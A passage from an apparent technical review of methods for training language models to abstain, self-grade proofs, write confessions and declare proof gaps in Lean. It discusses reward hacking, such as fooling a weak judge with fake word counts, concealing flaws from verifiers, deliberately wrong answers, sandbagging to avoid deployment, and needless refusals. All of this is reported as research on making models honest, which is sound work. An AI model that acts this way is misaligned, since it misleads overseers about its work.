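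On open-ended mathematics, however, the same 2B model almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning had no abstentions to reinforce. With an abstention reward of a = −0.25, it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it first on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. With a = −0.5, that version abstained on 39% of the problems, and its share of correct answers fell to 35%, from 46% before any training. Similarly, a model that never flags a step in its own attempts will probably need examples of flags before a reward for them can have any effect.

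A developer can avoid choosing a penalty in advance by having the model state its confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a *Brier score* to the reward for correctness. If the model states confidence q, it loses (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. Its average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its probability of being correct, p. The model therefore does best by stating its confidence accurately. That maximum is p², so answers that are more likely to be correct can still earn a higher reward. Damani and colleagues report that the method improves both accuracy and calibration. Each reader can then decide how much confidence to require.

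### Rewards that ask what is missing

In the experiments described so far, every question had an answer, and the model had reason to abstain only if it couldn't find the answer. Other researchers train on questions that nobody can answer because some information is missing. Abstentions are then easy to check because the dataset records which questions are unanswerable and often what they lack.

#### Abstain-R1

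One question in *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) defines x by cos(arctan x) = x and asks for x² + y without saying what y is. On an unanswerable question like this one, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus another 0.7 if the model correctly names what is missing. A small verifier checks this by comparing the model's explanation with a reference. On a solvable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and "I don't know" earns −1. Every response can also earn 1 for following the required format.

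Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, first on example answers and then with this reward. The share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, and the share for which it correctly named what was missing rose from 0.6% to 55.1%. The far larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.2% and 46.5% on the same two measures.

On solvable questions, accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and needless refusals rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. But when Liang and colleagues left the unanswerable questions out of training, the model reached 67.5% accuracy and refused only 0.5% of solvable questions. By this fairer comparison, learning to abstain lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

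The model seems to have learned to explain its refusals mostly from the example answers, rather than from the reward for explanations. Without that reward, it still named the missing information in 50.2% of cases. Without the examples, it did so in only 8.5%, although it declined nearly as often as the full version.

#### Judge-Then-Solve

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is about models that write down a doubt and then answer anyway. On unanswerable questions, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 noticed missing information 45.3% of the time but declined to answer only 18.6% of the time.

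Their method, Judge-Then-Solve, makes the model begin by checking whether the question contains enough information and writing ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If it writes UNANSWERABLE, it has to stop and abstain. The reward has four parts:

- 1 for following this format
- 1 if the final response matches the verdict
- 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention, −1 for abstaining on a solvable question, and 0 for any other response
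- up to 0.1 either way for the length of failed responses, which favours short ones on unanswerable questions and long ones on solvable questions

After training, the DeepSeek model noticed missing information in 88.7% of unanswerable questions and declined to answer 88.5%. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, training raised the rate of noticing from 52.9% to 72.9% and the rate of declining from 21.1% to 72.4%. The two rates nearly match partly because the format requires a model to stop once it writes UNANSWERABLE. When prompted to check for missing information instead of being trained, the Qwen model noticed it almost as often (72.8%) but declined only 65.8% of the questions. For that model, training improved on prompting by making it more likely to decline once it had noticed that information was missing.

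Training moderately reduced both models' performance on solvable questions. Both had answered every solvable question before training, but afterwards DeepSeek answered 92.4% and Qwen 94.7%. Accuracy fell from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

#### SURE

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models often identify missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carry on. Their SURE reward, short for "sufficiency-aware reasoning efficiency", penalises the rest:

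r = 0.5 + 0.5 · acc − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Here acc is 1 for a right answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. A model that identifies the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains receives a reward of 0.625 if its reasoning is 40 sentences long in total, or about 0.92 if it stops after 12.

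SURE raised correct abstentions by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the abstract gives 14.7%) across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It also shortened reasoning by 44% and lowered accuracy on solvable questions by 3 points. An ordinary length penalty lowered accuracy by 9 points. A reward for accuracy alone lowered it by 2 points and also improved abstention, so SURE's main advantage over that reward was shorter reasoning.

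The model could increase its reward under this formula by mentioning the missing information later. If it writes the same 40 sentences but moves the first mention to sentence 38, its reward rises from 0.625 to 0.975. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no sign of this. The reasoning got shorter, and the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

### From a missing premise to a missing step

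These methods show that a model can learn to act on a doubt that it would otherwise ignore. But a gap in a derivation usually isn't a missing premise. The question contains everything necessary, and the model has failed to find one of the steps. The main payoffs for this case are the ones on solvable questions:

| Response | Abstain-R1 | Judge-Then-Solve | SURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable question, right answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
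| Solvable question, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable question, "I don't know" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Unanswerable question, "I don't know" | 0.3, or 1 with the right explanation | 1 | 0.5 |

The table leaves out the rewards for format, consistency and length. Suppose a problem is clearly solvable but the model has only a 5% chance of solving it. Under Abstain-R1, answering gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets −1. A model stuck on one lemma in the proof of a true theorem is in this position, so bluffing gets it a higher average reward than admitting it is stuck.

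Removing the penalty isn't a good solution. When Liang and colleagues removed it, needless refusals rose from 20.4% to 36.2% and accuracy fell to 46.1%. The penalty reduces needless refusals, but it also punishes honest reports of failure because the reward function scores both the same way.

A model can often notice a missing premise by reading the question carefully, but it may not discover a missing step until it has tried to prove it. Under Judge-Then-Solve, the model would already have written ANSWERABLE by then. SURE penalises reasoning after the first doubt about missing information. Applying the same penalty to doubts about a step could discourage the work that would fill the gap.

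*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model abstain partway through its reasoning. A small network reads the model's activations at each token and estimates the probability that the final answer will be right. When this probability falls below the reward for abstaining, the model stops. Phi-3, an older model, answered 16% of olympiad problems correctly. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% under simpler rules for abstaining.

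The point where the estimate drops might help locate a gap, although Davidov and colleagues did not test this. The estimate concerns only the final answer, so it could stay high throughout the false 4k+1 proof, whose conclusion is true. The method also stops the attempt without identifying which step failed.

Learning to refuse doesn't necessarily make a model check its work. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse to act on analyses that don't support their causal claims, for example because they ignore a common cause. After training, the model refused all 40 flawed analyses, up from 25%, and named the specific flaw each time. It wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound claims. But it almost never checked a number or a calculation, before or after training. When Yin scrambled the pairing of claims and answers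 in the training data, the model refused 91.1% of the sound claims.

Yin's study is small and used other models to rate the responses, but it suggests that a model can learn to recognise a few common kinds of flaw without learning to verify anything. Many gaps in derivations don't match a familiar pattern, and finding them requires working through the step.

Abstaining on a whole derivation also discards its sound steps, which the model could keep if it flagged only the doubtful ones. Suppose a derivation has 20 steps, each with an independent 97% chance of being justified. The chance that all 20 are justified is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. With λ = 2.34, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when that chance is above 70%, so the model should withhold the whole derivation, even though on average fewer than one of the 20 steps is unjustified.

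However, the model can't apply the 70% threshold to each step. If every step had a 70% chance of being justified, the whole derivation would have less than a 0.1% chance. Each step needs about a 98% chance for the whole derivation to reach 70%.

The right way to reward a flag depends on what the grader can check. A model that flags the false 4k+1 step can give the counterexample 21 = 3 · 7, which a program can confirm just as it confirms a bug. The corresponding step in the 4k+3 proof is true and has no counterexample, so the model can only report that its proof is missing. If a developer rewards such flags without checking them, flagging becomes the safe option, like "I don't know" in the abstention runs, and the model may learn to flag everything. To prevent this, the grader would have to check that the conclusion depends on the flagged step and that the text doesn't prove that step.

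## Training a model to report the gaps in its own answer

A model can give its best derivation with a report of its flaws instead of abstaining, and developers can reward the report too. Whether the report is honest depends on who checks it and how much admitting a flaw reduces the model's reward.

### When no reward covers the report

If the training reward doesn't depend on whether a model admits failure, chance seems to largely determine whether the model keeps doing so. Feng, Goodman and colleagues tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), using a game in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, as in 7 × 3 + 5 − 2 = 24. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from examples to admit failed attempts, trained it using GRPO with a final-answer reward, and repeated the training 20 times. The resulting models all solved between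 34% and 49% of the problems, but they admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

The average rate at which models admitted their failures barely changed (68% before training, 63% after), so the reward didn't consistently teach them to hide failures. It did little to determine whether a model admitted them, and even rounding errors could change the rate. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computation divided up each batch, which affects only rounding, the rate ranged from 19% to 85%. Two developers could follow the same recipe and get similar test scores, but end up with models that differ greatly in how often they admit failures. The effect may not be universal, since smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models showed no such spread.

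GRPO also somewhat discourages a model from admitting failure, because the sentence that admits it gets the same negative advantage as the failed attempt before it. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding that sentence from the penalty raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points but didn't reliably make the runs more alike.

The model also has to start the admission. In the number game, models nearly always reached a point where they could begin an admission, but differed in whether they made one. Inserting the paragraph break that preceded admissions in the training examples made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a note that a checker had rejected the answer didn't make them more consistent. So a model may have evidence that it failed and still not report the failure, because nothing triggers the report.

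Rewarding a model directly for admitting gaps works only while it still sometimes admits them. Jha and colleagues ran into this limit with "I don't know". Feng and colleagues penalised the model for drifting from its starting version on failed answers. Among a 7-billion-parameter model's failed answers, the share that falsely claimed success fell from 27% to 14%, and the share that ended without comment fell from 21% to 2%. In a smaller model, the penalty made admissions more consistent but reduced accuracy somewhat.

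### A prover that grades its own proofs

DeepSeekMath-V2 tended to label its own flawed proofs correct, so Shao and colleagues required it to evaluate its proof in every answer. The model writes the proof under one heading and the evaluation under another, and ends with a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1 on the verifier's scale. The evaluation has to cover the key steps or those the model was uncertain about, and explain how any error affects the solution.

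The prompt allows unfinished work. If the model can't fix a problem, "it's totally ok to faithfully present the issues in your final response". The worst response, according to the prompt, is a wrong solution that the model presents as correct.

The reward for a correctly formatted response is

R = 0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z

R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, s. R_Z rewards the self-grade, s′:

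R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) · R_meta

R_meta is the meta-verifier's grade for the evaluation, which is 1 if the faults it describes are real and match the grade. With an R_meta of 1, the main cases are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (complete) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (complete) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (details missing) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (details missing) | 1 | 0.50 |
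| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 1 | 0 |

The model gets the highest reward when it finds and repairs a flaw before answering. If it can't, it gets 0.24 more reward for admitting a fatal flaw than for denying it, but only 0.12 more for admitting missing details, so the incentive is weaker for smaller omissions.

An honest admission can still have a negative advantage. Suppose that in 16 attempts, the model writes 4 sound proofs and labels them sound, and writes 12 fatally flawed proofs, admitting the flaw in 6 and denying it in the other 6. The mean reward is 0.34, so without division by the standard deviation, the advantages are +0.66, −0.10 and −0.34 respectively. Training makes both kinds of flawed answer less likely, but it reduces denials more, so the model becomes more likely to admit the flaw when it writes a flawed proof.

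#### When the verifier misses the flaw

All this assumes that the verifier finds the flaw. Suppose instead that the model knows its proof has a fatal flaw, and that the verifier misses it with probability m and scores the proof 1. If the model admits the flaw, it earns 0.24 when the verifier finds it too. When the verifier misses it, the model earns 0.76, because its grade of 0 now disagrees with the verifier's score. If the model denies the flaw, it earns 0 when the verifier finds it and 1 when the verifier doesn't. The averages are

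admit: 0.76m + 0.24(1 − m)

deny: m

Admitting a fault scores 0.24(1 − 2m) more than denying it, so admitting scores higher only when m is below one half. Shao and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their formula. The threshold is lower if the meta-verifier sometimes rejects real faults. If it confirms a share c of them, admitting scores higher only when m < c/(1 + c), which is about 44% for c = 0.8. Denying a fault carries no such risk, because the meta-verifier accepts a report of no faults as reasonable.

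The larger term, weighted 0.76, still rewards proofs whose flaws escape the verifier, and the self-grade doesn't prevent this. Whether the model admits the flaw or denies it, its average reward rises with m. For example, if the model rewrites a flawed step so that m goes from 0.1 to 0.4, the average reward for honestly admitting the flaw rises from 0.29 to 0.45.

The reward also gives the model a reason to keep doubts out of the proof itself, where a reader would find them most useful. The verifier scores the proof without the self-evaluation, so a flag inside the proof could lead it to the flaw and bring m close to 0. With m at 0.4, the admission is worth 0.45 in the self-evaluation but only 0.24 inside the proof.

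Measured values of m are mostly well below one half. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as verifiers on 300 proofs, using a jury of three other models as the standard for correctness. When acceptance required approval in all eight checks, the three versions accepted 4.5%, 12.4% and 31.6% of the flawed proofs.

But an average can hide flaws that a verifier nearly always misses. One of the 300 proofs relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion, yet all 24 checks gave the proof full marks. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the official graders gave NVIDIA's proofs for Problems 3 and 6 one point out of seven each. Both the system's own verifiers and the jury had scored them too highly. For flaws like these, m is near 1, and a model that had detected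 them would earn more reward by not reporting them.

A verifier that is too strict distorts the self-grade in the other direction. NVIDIA's competition panel, which accepted a proof only if all 16 checks passed it, rejected 81% of the proofs that the jury considered correct. If that panel supplied s in DeepSeek's formula, a model with a sound proof would get a higher reward by inventing a fault, unless the meta-verifier caught more than three quarters of invented faults.

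#### What the self-grades are good for

Shao and colleagues tested the self-grades on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The model wrote a proof and evaluated it, then received its own output and tried to fix the faults it had listed. It stopped when it gave itself a score of 1 or after eight attempts. They ran this 32 times per problem.

The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the model got more attempts. The proofs it graded highest were also much better than its average proof, so its grades were informative about proof quality. However, DeepSeek's own verifier scored the proofs in this test, so a flaw that the verifier tends to miss would have gone undetected in both training and testing.

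With a larger search, the finished system solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, as graded by human experts. Shao and colleagues add that when the model doesn't fully solve a problem, it typically identifies the real faults in its proof. This is the paper's claim most relevant to flagging unresolved steps, but they give no count, and the model failed to fully solve only four problems across the three contests.

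#### Successors without the self-grade

Moshkov and colleagues largely copied DeepSeek's reward but changed the weights to 1 and 0, so the self-grade no longer counted. Their system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. Separate checks identified what the model should revise. The team didn't compare this reward with the original, so keeping the self-grade in the reward might have raised the score. But a system can evidently score well without it, and developers may drop it first when nobody scores the system on honesty.

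Another of NVIDIA's models did learn to evaluate itself, by imitating 58,543 example proofs that each came with a self-evaluation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used DeepSeek's loop of writing, checking and revising with a much smaller model than DeepSeek's. Its score on a set of hard olympiad problems, as judged by a model grader, rose from 40.7 to 53.4 over five rounds. This is good evidence that self-checking helps solve problems, but the score doesn't measure whether the model honestly reports the faults that remain after the last round.

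### Confessions

OpenAI's approach separates the report from the answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a *confession* as a second output, which the model writes after its answer when a system message asks for it. It contains:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions and goals that the answer should have met
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
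- a list of uncertainties and difficult judgement calls

A reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and earns additional reward for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the proceeds.

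#### Why admitting should be easier than lying

Barak and colleagues accept that a model which can fool the judge of its answers could also fool the judge of its confessions, but argue that it would usually get more reward by confessing truthfully. For example, a model might have a 10% chance of solving a hard coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it would get more reward on average by cheating. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can now show exactly how it cheated. If the judge accepts such an admission more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by admitting it cheated.

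This method relies on admissions being easy to write and easy to check. The judge only has to confirm the fault the model names, rather than search the whole answer as it would after a denial. Gaps suit this method fairly well because a judge can look at the named line and see that the proof is missing, even if the model has no counterexample.

Barak and colleagues report an experiment in which OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both outputs. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the count was right, much as a writer might put "by a standard argument" in place of a step they haven't worked out. Its chain of thought included a statement that the counts might not be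 exact.

The model then reported in its confession that it had tried and failed to alternate the counts. During training, the judge got worse at spotting answers with wrong counts, while the confessions about those answers became almost 100% accurate. Neither post reports results for this experiment without the reward for confessing, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The result is still encouraging because a hackable judge was enough to train honest reports.

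#### What the training changed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a 2025 model, to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, broken instructions and invented facts. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. If this is a share of all responses, as it seems to be, it is a poor measure of how many violations go unconfessed. At that rate, a model that breaks instructions 50% of the time would fail to confess about 9% of its violations, while one that breaks them 10% of the time would fail to confess 44%.

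Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, its confessions changed little, because even before training they mostly reported this or didn't mention the subject. When it had misbehaved, it became more likely to report failing a specific goal and less likely to write that it was unsure. The model may have learned to check more thoroughly or to commit to a verdict, so this change doesn't necessarily mean that it lied before.

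For a derivation, that shift could even make the report worse. "I am unsure whether this lemma holds" is an accurate report on a step that is neither proved nor refuted. In this comparison, a confession counted fully only if it tied the misbehaviour to a failed goal, so a doubt listed under "uncertainties" counted for less. A developer who wants a model to flag unresolved steps would have to count a report of "unresolved" as fully as a report of "failed".

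Results on one test got worse after training. In this test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, the model is told that a score above 50% will prevent its deployment. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay under the limit. This omission matters to someone studying the model's motives, but a reader who only wants to know which step is unproved doesn't need the motive.

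### When an admission reveals something new

The two designs differ most when the model reports a flaw that the verifier would miss on its own. DeepSeek's verifier scores the answer without using the self-evaluation, so the model loses the reward for its self-grade because that grade disagrees with the verifier's score. OpenAI's judge reads the admission and can check the flaw it describes. The table shows several ways the reward could treat such an admission, using DeepSeek's weights and assuming that the meta-verifier confirms every real flaw.

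| Effect of a confirmed admission | Admitting earns on average | Denying earns on average | Admitting pays when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in DeepSeekMath-V2 | 0.76m + 0.24(1 − m) | m | m < 0.5 |
| It lowers the proof's score, and the self-grade counts as right | 0.24 | m | m < 0.24 |
| The proof keeps its score, and the self-grade counts as right | 0.76m + 0.24 | m | always, unless m = 1 |

If admitting a flaw lowers the proof's score, the model loses reward for helping the verifier, even though a lower score seems fair for a flawed proof. If the score is left alone, the model gets more reward for admitting almost any flaw than for denying it, which is the principle behind confessions. When the meta-verifier confirms only a share c of real flaws, admission earns more under this rule if c > m, which is equivalent to Barak and colleagues' condition. With m = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the model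 gets more reward for denial under DeepSeek's rule and for admission under the separated one.

These are calculations from the formula, not experiments. Separation also does not change the incentive to hide flaws from the verifier, because an answer with an undetected gap still earns full marks. But it gives the developer a list of such gaps, which they could use to improve the verifier for the next round of training.

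### Gaps that the model hasn't noticed

OpenAI found that almost all the failures to confess came from confusion. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that the model more often fails to confess when it is confused than when it misbehaves on purpose.

This is the most important limit for derivations, because an unnoticed gap is a form of confusion. A model that gets stuck on a lemma and writes "by a standard argument" can roughly identify what is missing, and a reward for honesty encourages it to report the gap. A model that accepts the false 4k+1 step would list "prove the theorem" among its goals and mark it as met, so its confession would be honest but useless. The reward might not correct this either, since the judge has no answer key and may accept the step too.

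Suppose a model detects 60% of the gaps in its derivations and reports 80% of those, so the reader learns of 48% of the gaps. Perfect honesty about the gaps it detects would raise this only to 60%. Any further gain requires better detection, and the tests of graders and agents described earlier suggest there is a lot of room for improvement.

Asking for the report might help a little, because models often reject their own faulty steps on a second look. But this checking works best one step at a time, and a confession is organized by goal, of which a long proof may have only one. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that the confession's rigid structure may miss problems that nobody thought to ask about but that might show up in a chain of thought. Asking for a separate entry on every essential claim would suit derivations better, but it would also risk false alarms. Neither of OpenAI's posts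 includes a test of confessions on proofs.

### Who sees the report

In DeepSeek's format, the evaluation comes directly after the proof, so anyone who reads the whole response sees the faults the model reported. But the faults aren't marked in the proof itself, so they are lost if someone copies it into a paper without the evaluation.

A confession appears only if someone requests it, and the answer may still look complete. OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models during training and after release. The admissions in them don't count as flags until a product shows them to its users. According to Barak and colleagues, confessions were often less useful to monitors than the chain of thought for detecting whether something like a hint had influenced an answer. But confessions also work for models that write no chain of thought.

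OpenAI keeps the two rewards apart, but both outputs come from the same network, so training one can still change the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its answer. Developers can then train the reporter to flag problems as readily as they like without affecting the answers, but readers have to deal with the false alarms.

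The most direct option is to reward candour in the answer itself. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, added a small amount of such training to an ordinary mix. They wrote realistic conversations about health, law, science, engineering and other subjects, and rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and admitting uncertainty instead of overstating a conclusion. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one given the same amount of ordinary training. The evaluations covered deception, cheating and harmful advice, among other things. Training on health conversations alone also reduced deception and cheating outside health.

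This is the broadest evidence outside mathematics that training for honesty carries over to new subjects, but it is also the least specific. The training rewarded many traits at once, so the effect of rewarding admissions of uncertainty can't be separated from the rest, and the evaluations didn't count missing steps. DeepSeek's self-grade has a precise target but was tested only on mathematics. Confessions fall between the two, since OpenAI tested them on several kinds of misbehaviour, but these were all broken instructions or shortcuts, not flaws in an argument.

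### Stating a confidence

A model can also report its uncertainty as a number. Damani and colleagues tested their Brier-score reward, which favors correct answers and accurate confidence, on a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions that require combining several documents, the model's expected calibration error was 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.03 after training with their reward, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

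The improvement partly carried over to six other sets of questions, which ranged from trivia to graduate-level science. The untrained model's calibration error on these was 0.40. Ordinary training on the document questions raised it to 0.46, and training with the Brier score lowered it to 0.21. The evidence outside mathematics is therefore stronger for stated confidence than for DeepSeek's self-grade, and stated confidence can also convey more information. A model maximizes its expected reward for the self-grade by choosing the more likely verdict, so if it estimates a 40% chance of a fatal flaw, it should grade its proof 1, whereas under the Brier score it should state 60% confidence.

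#### Paying too much for the report

Rewards for confidence can go wrong in a way that applies to every kind of report. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show that some of them pay a model to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose the Brier penalty has weight k, so that an answer with stated confidence q earns 1 − k(1 − q)² if it is right and −kq² if it is wrong. A well-calibrated model with probability p of being right then earns on average

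p − kp(1 − p)

For k = 1 this is p², which is never negative. For k = 2 and p = 0.4, it is 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08. The model would score higher by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence close to zero, which loses almost nothing. With k = 2, this strategy scores higher whenever p is below one half.

Tan and colleagues observed models doing this selectively on real datasets. They prove that a reward is safe if it favours accurate confidence and gives a right answer at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. Here those amounts are 1 − k and 0, so k can't exceed 1. They also prove that every safe reward is equivalent to a weighted mixture of the previous section's abstention rewards at different thresholds, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers.

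The same test applies to the self-grade. A model could plant an obvious error in its proof, admit it, and get a reward of 0.24. With DeepSeek's weights, this never beats a real attempt, because even a proof whose chance p of passing is below one half gets at least 0.24 + 0.52p on average. If the self-grade had the larger weight, planting errors would get a higher reward than a real attempt on hard problems. Confessions avoid the problem differently, by giving an answer no credit for what the model later confesses about it.

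#### Confidence in single steps

A single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show where a gap is. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This helps with proofs, where a model may be sure that the theorem is true but much less sure of its argument. However, the added score still covers the reasoning as a whole.

*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to attach a numerical confidence score to individual factual statements as it writes a long answer. Of the methods for training stated confidence, this is the closest to flagging unresolved reasoning steps, although each score concerns whether a factual statement is true.

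A true statement in a derivation is still a gap if the derivation doesn't justify it. The claim that N has a prime factor of the form 4k+3 deserves a confidence near 100%, but the covered proof gives no reason for it. A model trained this way could put "99%" beside that line and be perfectly calibrated. To flag the gap, it would need to estimate whether the preceding lines establish the claim. Rewarding that estimate requires a rule for how much of the argument must be written out.

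## Proof formats that force every gap to be declared

In ordinary prose, a model can hide a gap in a proof, and a verifier may miss it. A *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, requires the model to put something visible in place of any step it leaves out. Lean is the proof assistant AI researchers use most.

### A lemma left as "sorry"

A Lean proof begins with a formal statement of the theorem. The author then writes commands that, for example, split the argument into cases or apply an earlier lemma. Lean expands these into a complete proof made of elementary steps, and a small program called the *kernel* checks each step against the rules of the logic. If a step doesn't follow, Lean reports an error. A phrase such as "by a standard residue argument" isn't a command, so it can appear only in a comment, which Lean ignores.

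An author who can't prove a step can write `sorry` where the proof should be. Here is the 4k+3 argument with its middle missing:

```lean
theorem has_factor (N : ℕ) (hN : N % 4 = 3) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p ∣ N ∧ p % 4 = 3 := by
  sorry

theorem new_prime (L : List ℕ) (N : ℕ) (hN : N % 4 = 3)
    (hL : ∀ q ∈ L, ¬ q ∣ N) :
    ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ p % 4 = 3 ∧ p ∉ L := by
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hdvd, hmod⟩ := has_factor N hN
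  exact ⟨p, hp, hmod, fun h => hL p h hdvd⟩
```

Here `N % 4` is the remainder of N on division by 4, and `p ∣ N` means that p divides N. The first theorem states that N has a prime factor of the form 4k+3. The second uses this to find such a prime outside the list L, given that nothing on the list divides N. Lean compiles the file but prints the warning "declaration uses `sorry`" beside `has_factor`, so the reader can see exactly which part is missing. The flag doesn't depend on the model being honest about the gap, because the file would not compile if the model left the proof out.

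The warning appears only beside `has_factor`, so someone who looks only at `new_prime` could miss it. The command `#print axioms new_prime` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including `sorryAx`, the axiom that every `sorry` uses.

A `sorry` doesn't show whether the gap can be filled. If we change every 3 in the example to a 1, the file compiles with the same warning, although `has_factor` is now false for N = 21. The difference appears only when someone tries to replace the `sorry` with a proof.

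Placeholders can also test a proof plan. In *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), an agent splits a lemma into subgoals in Rocq, another proof assistant, and writes the placeholder `admit` for each one. If Rocq accepts this skeleton, the lemma follows from the subgoals. Other agents then try to prove the subgoals, and an agent that fails has to report what it was missing, so the system can locate gaps it can't fill.

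### Turning an informal proof into a formal one

Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, describe Theo, a system of AI agents that translates research papers into Lean. It first defines any concepts that Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, lacks, and tests each definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it. It then works on the proof:

1. One agent writes an informal proof, based on the paper's own argument if there is one.
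2. A critic reads the proof and returns a list of questions. It asks about hidden assumptions, undefined terms, unstated cases and every appeal to a "standard argument". The first agent answers by rewriting the proof, until the critic has no more questions or the rounds run out.
3. Other agents split the proof into lemmas and state each one in Lean, with `sorry` as its proof.
4. A prover proves the main theorem from these unproved lemmas, then proves the lemmas in the same way.

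Theo proves the main theorem first because a lemma can look reasonable and still be too weak to use. Attempting the main proof exposes such a lemma before the system spends any effort on it.

The critic reads only prose, so it can miss gaps, as any informal verifier can. But if it accepted the false 4k+1 step, the prover could never replace the `sorry` with a proof, and the gap would stay visible.

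Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran Theo on the main theorems of seven papers, five of them from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. In a combinatorics paper by Pham, Theo found that one lemma is false as stated and produced a counterexample that Lean verified. The paper's proof of a key bound relies on that lemma, so it fails as written. Human experts confirmed the gap, which the STOC referees had evidently missed. The bound may still be true, so Theo entered it as a single *axiom*, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and proved everything else. Readers of the Lean version can therefore see exactly which step is missing.

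Theo also uses axioms for results that a paper cites from earlier work. Two of the seven formalisations needed no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones, and the others needed between one and three. But one of the two papers that needed no extra axioms makes a claim that it supports only with numerical evidence. Theo left this claim out of the formal statements instead of adding it as an axiom, so a reader can't tell from the axiom list that it is unproved.

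### Splitting a proof without leaving natural language

Much current mathematics uses concepts that no formal library contains. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, therefore keep the proof in ordinary language but divide it into modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. The false 4k+1 step would become something like this:

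> Premises: p₁, …, pᵣ are primes of the form 4k+1, and N = 4p₁p₂⋯pᵣ + 1.
> Conclusion: N has a prime factor of the form 4k+1.
> Proof: By a standard residue argument.

A record of which modules use which others must contain no loops, which rules out circular arguments between modules. A second record shows which modules share assumptions, so a definition given for a whole section doesn't have to be repeated.

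A model translates the proof into this format and then checks each module separately, assuming that any conclusions the module uses from other modules are correct. Another call to the model turns the objections into a verdict, at a strictness the user chooses. In one olympiad proof, an early result showed that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma used this as if it showed that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The checker was given the earlier result as a separate statement and caught the change.

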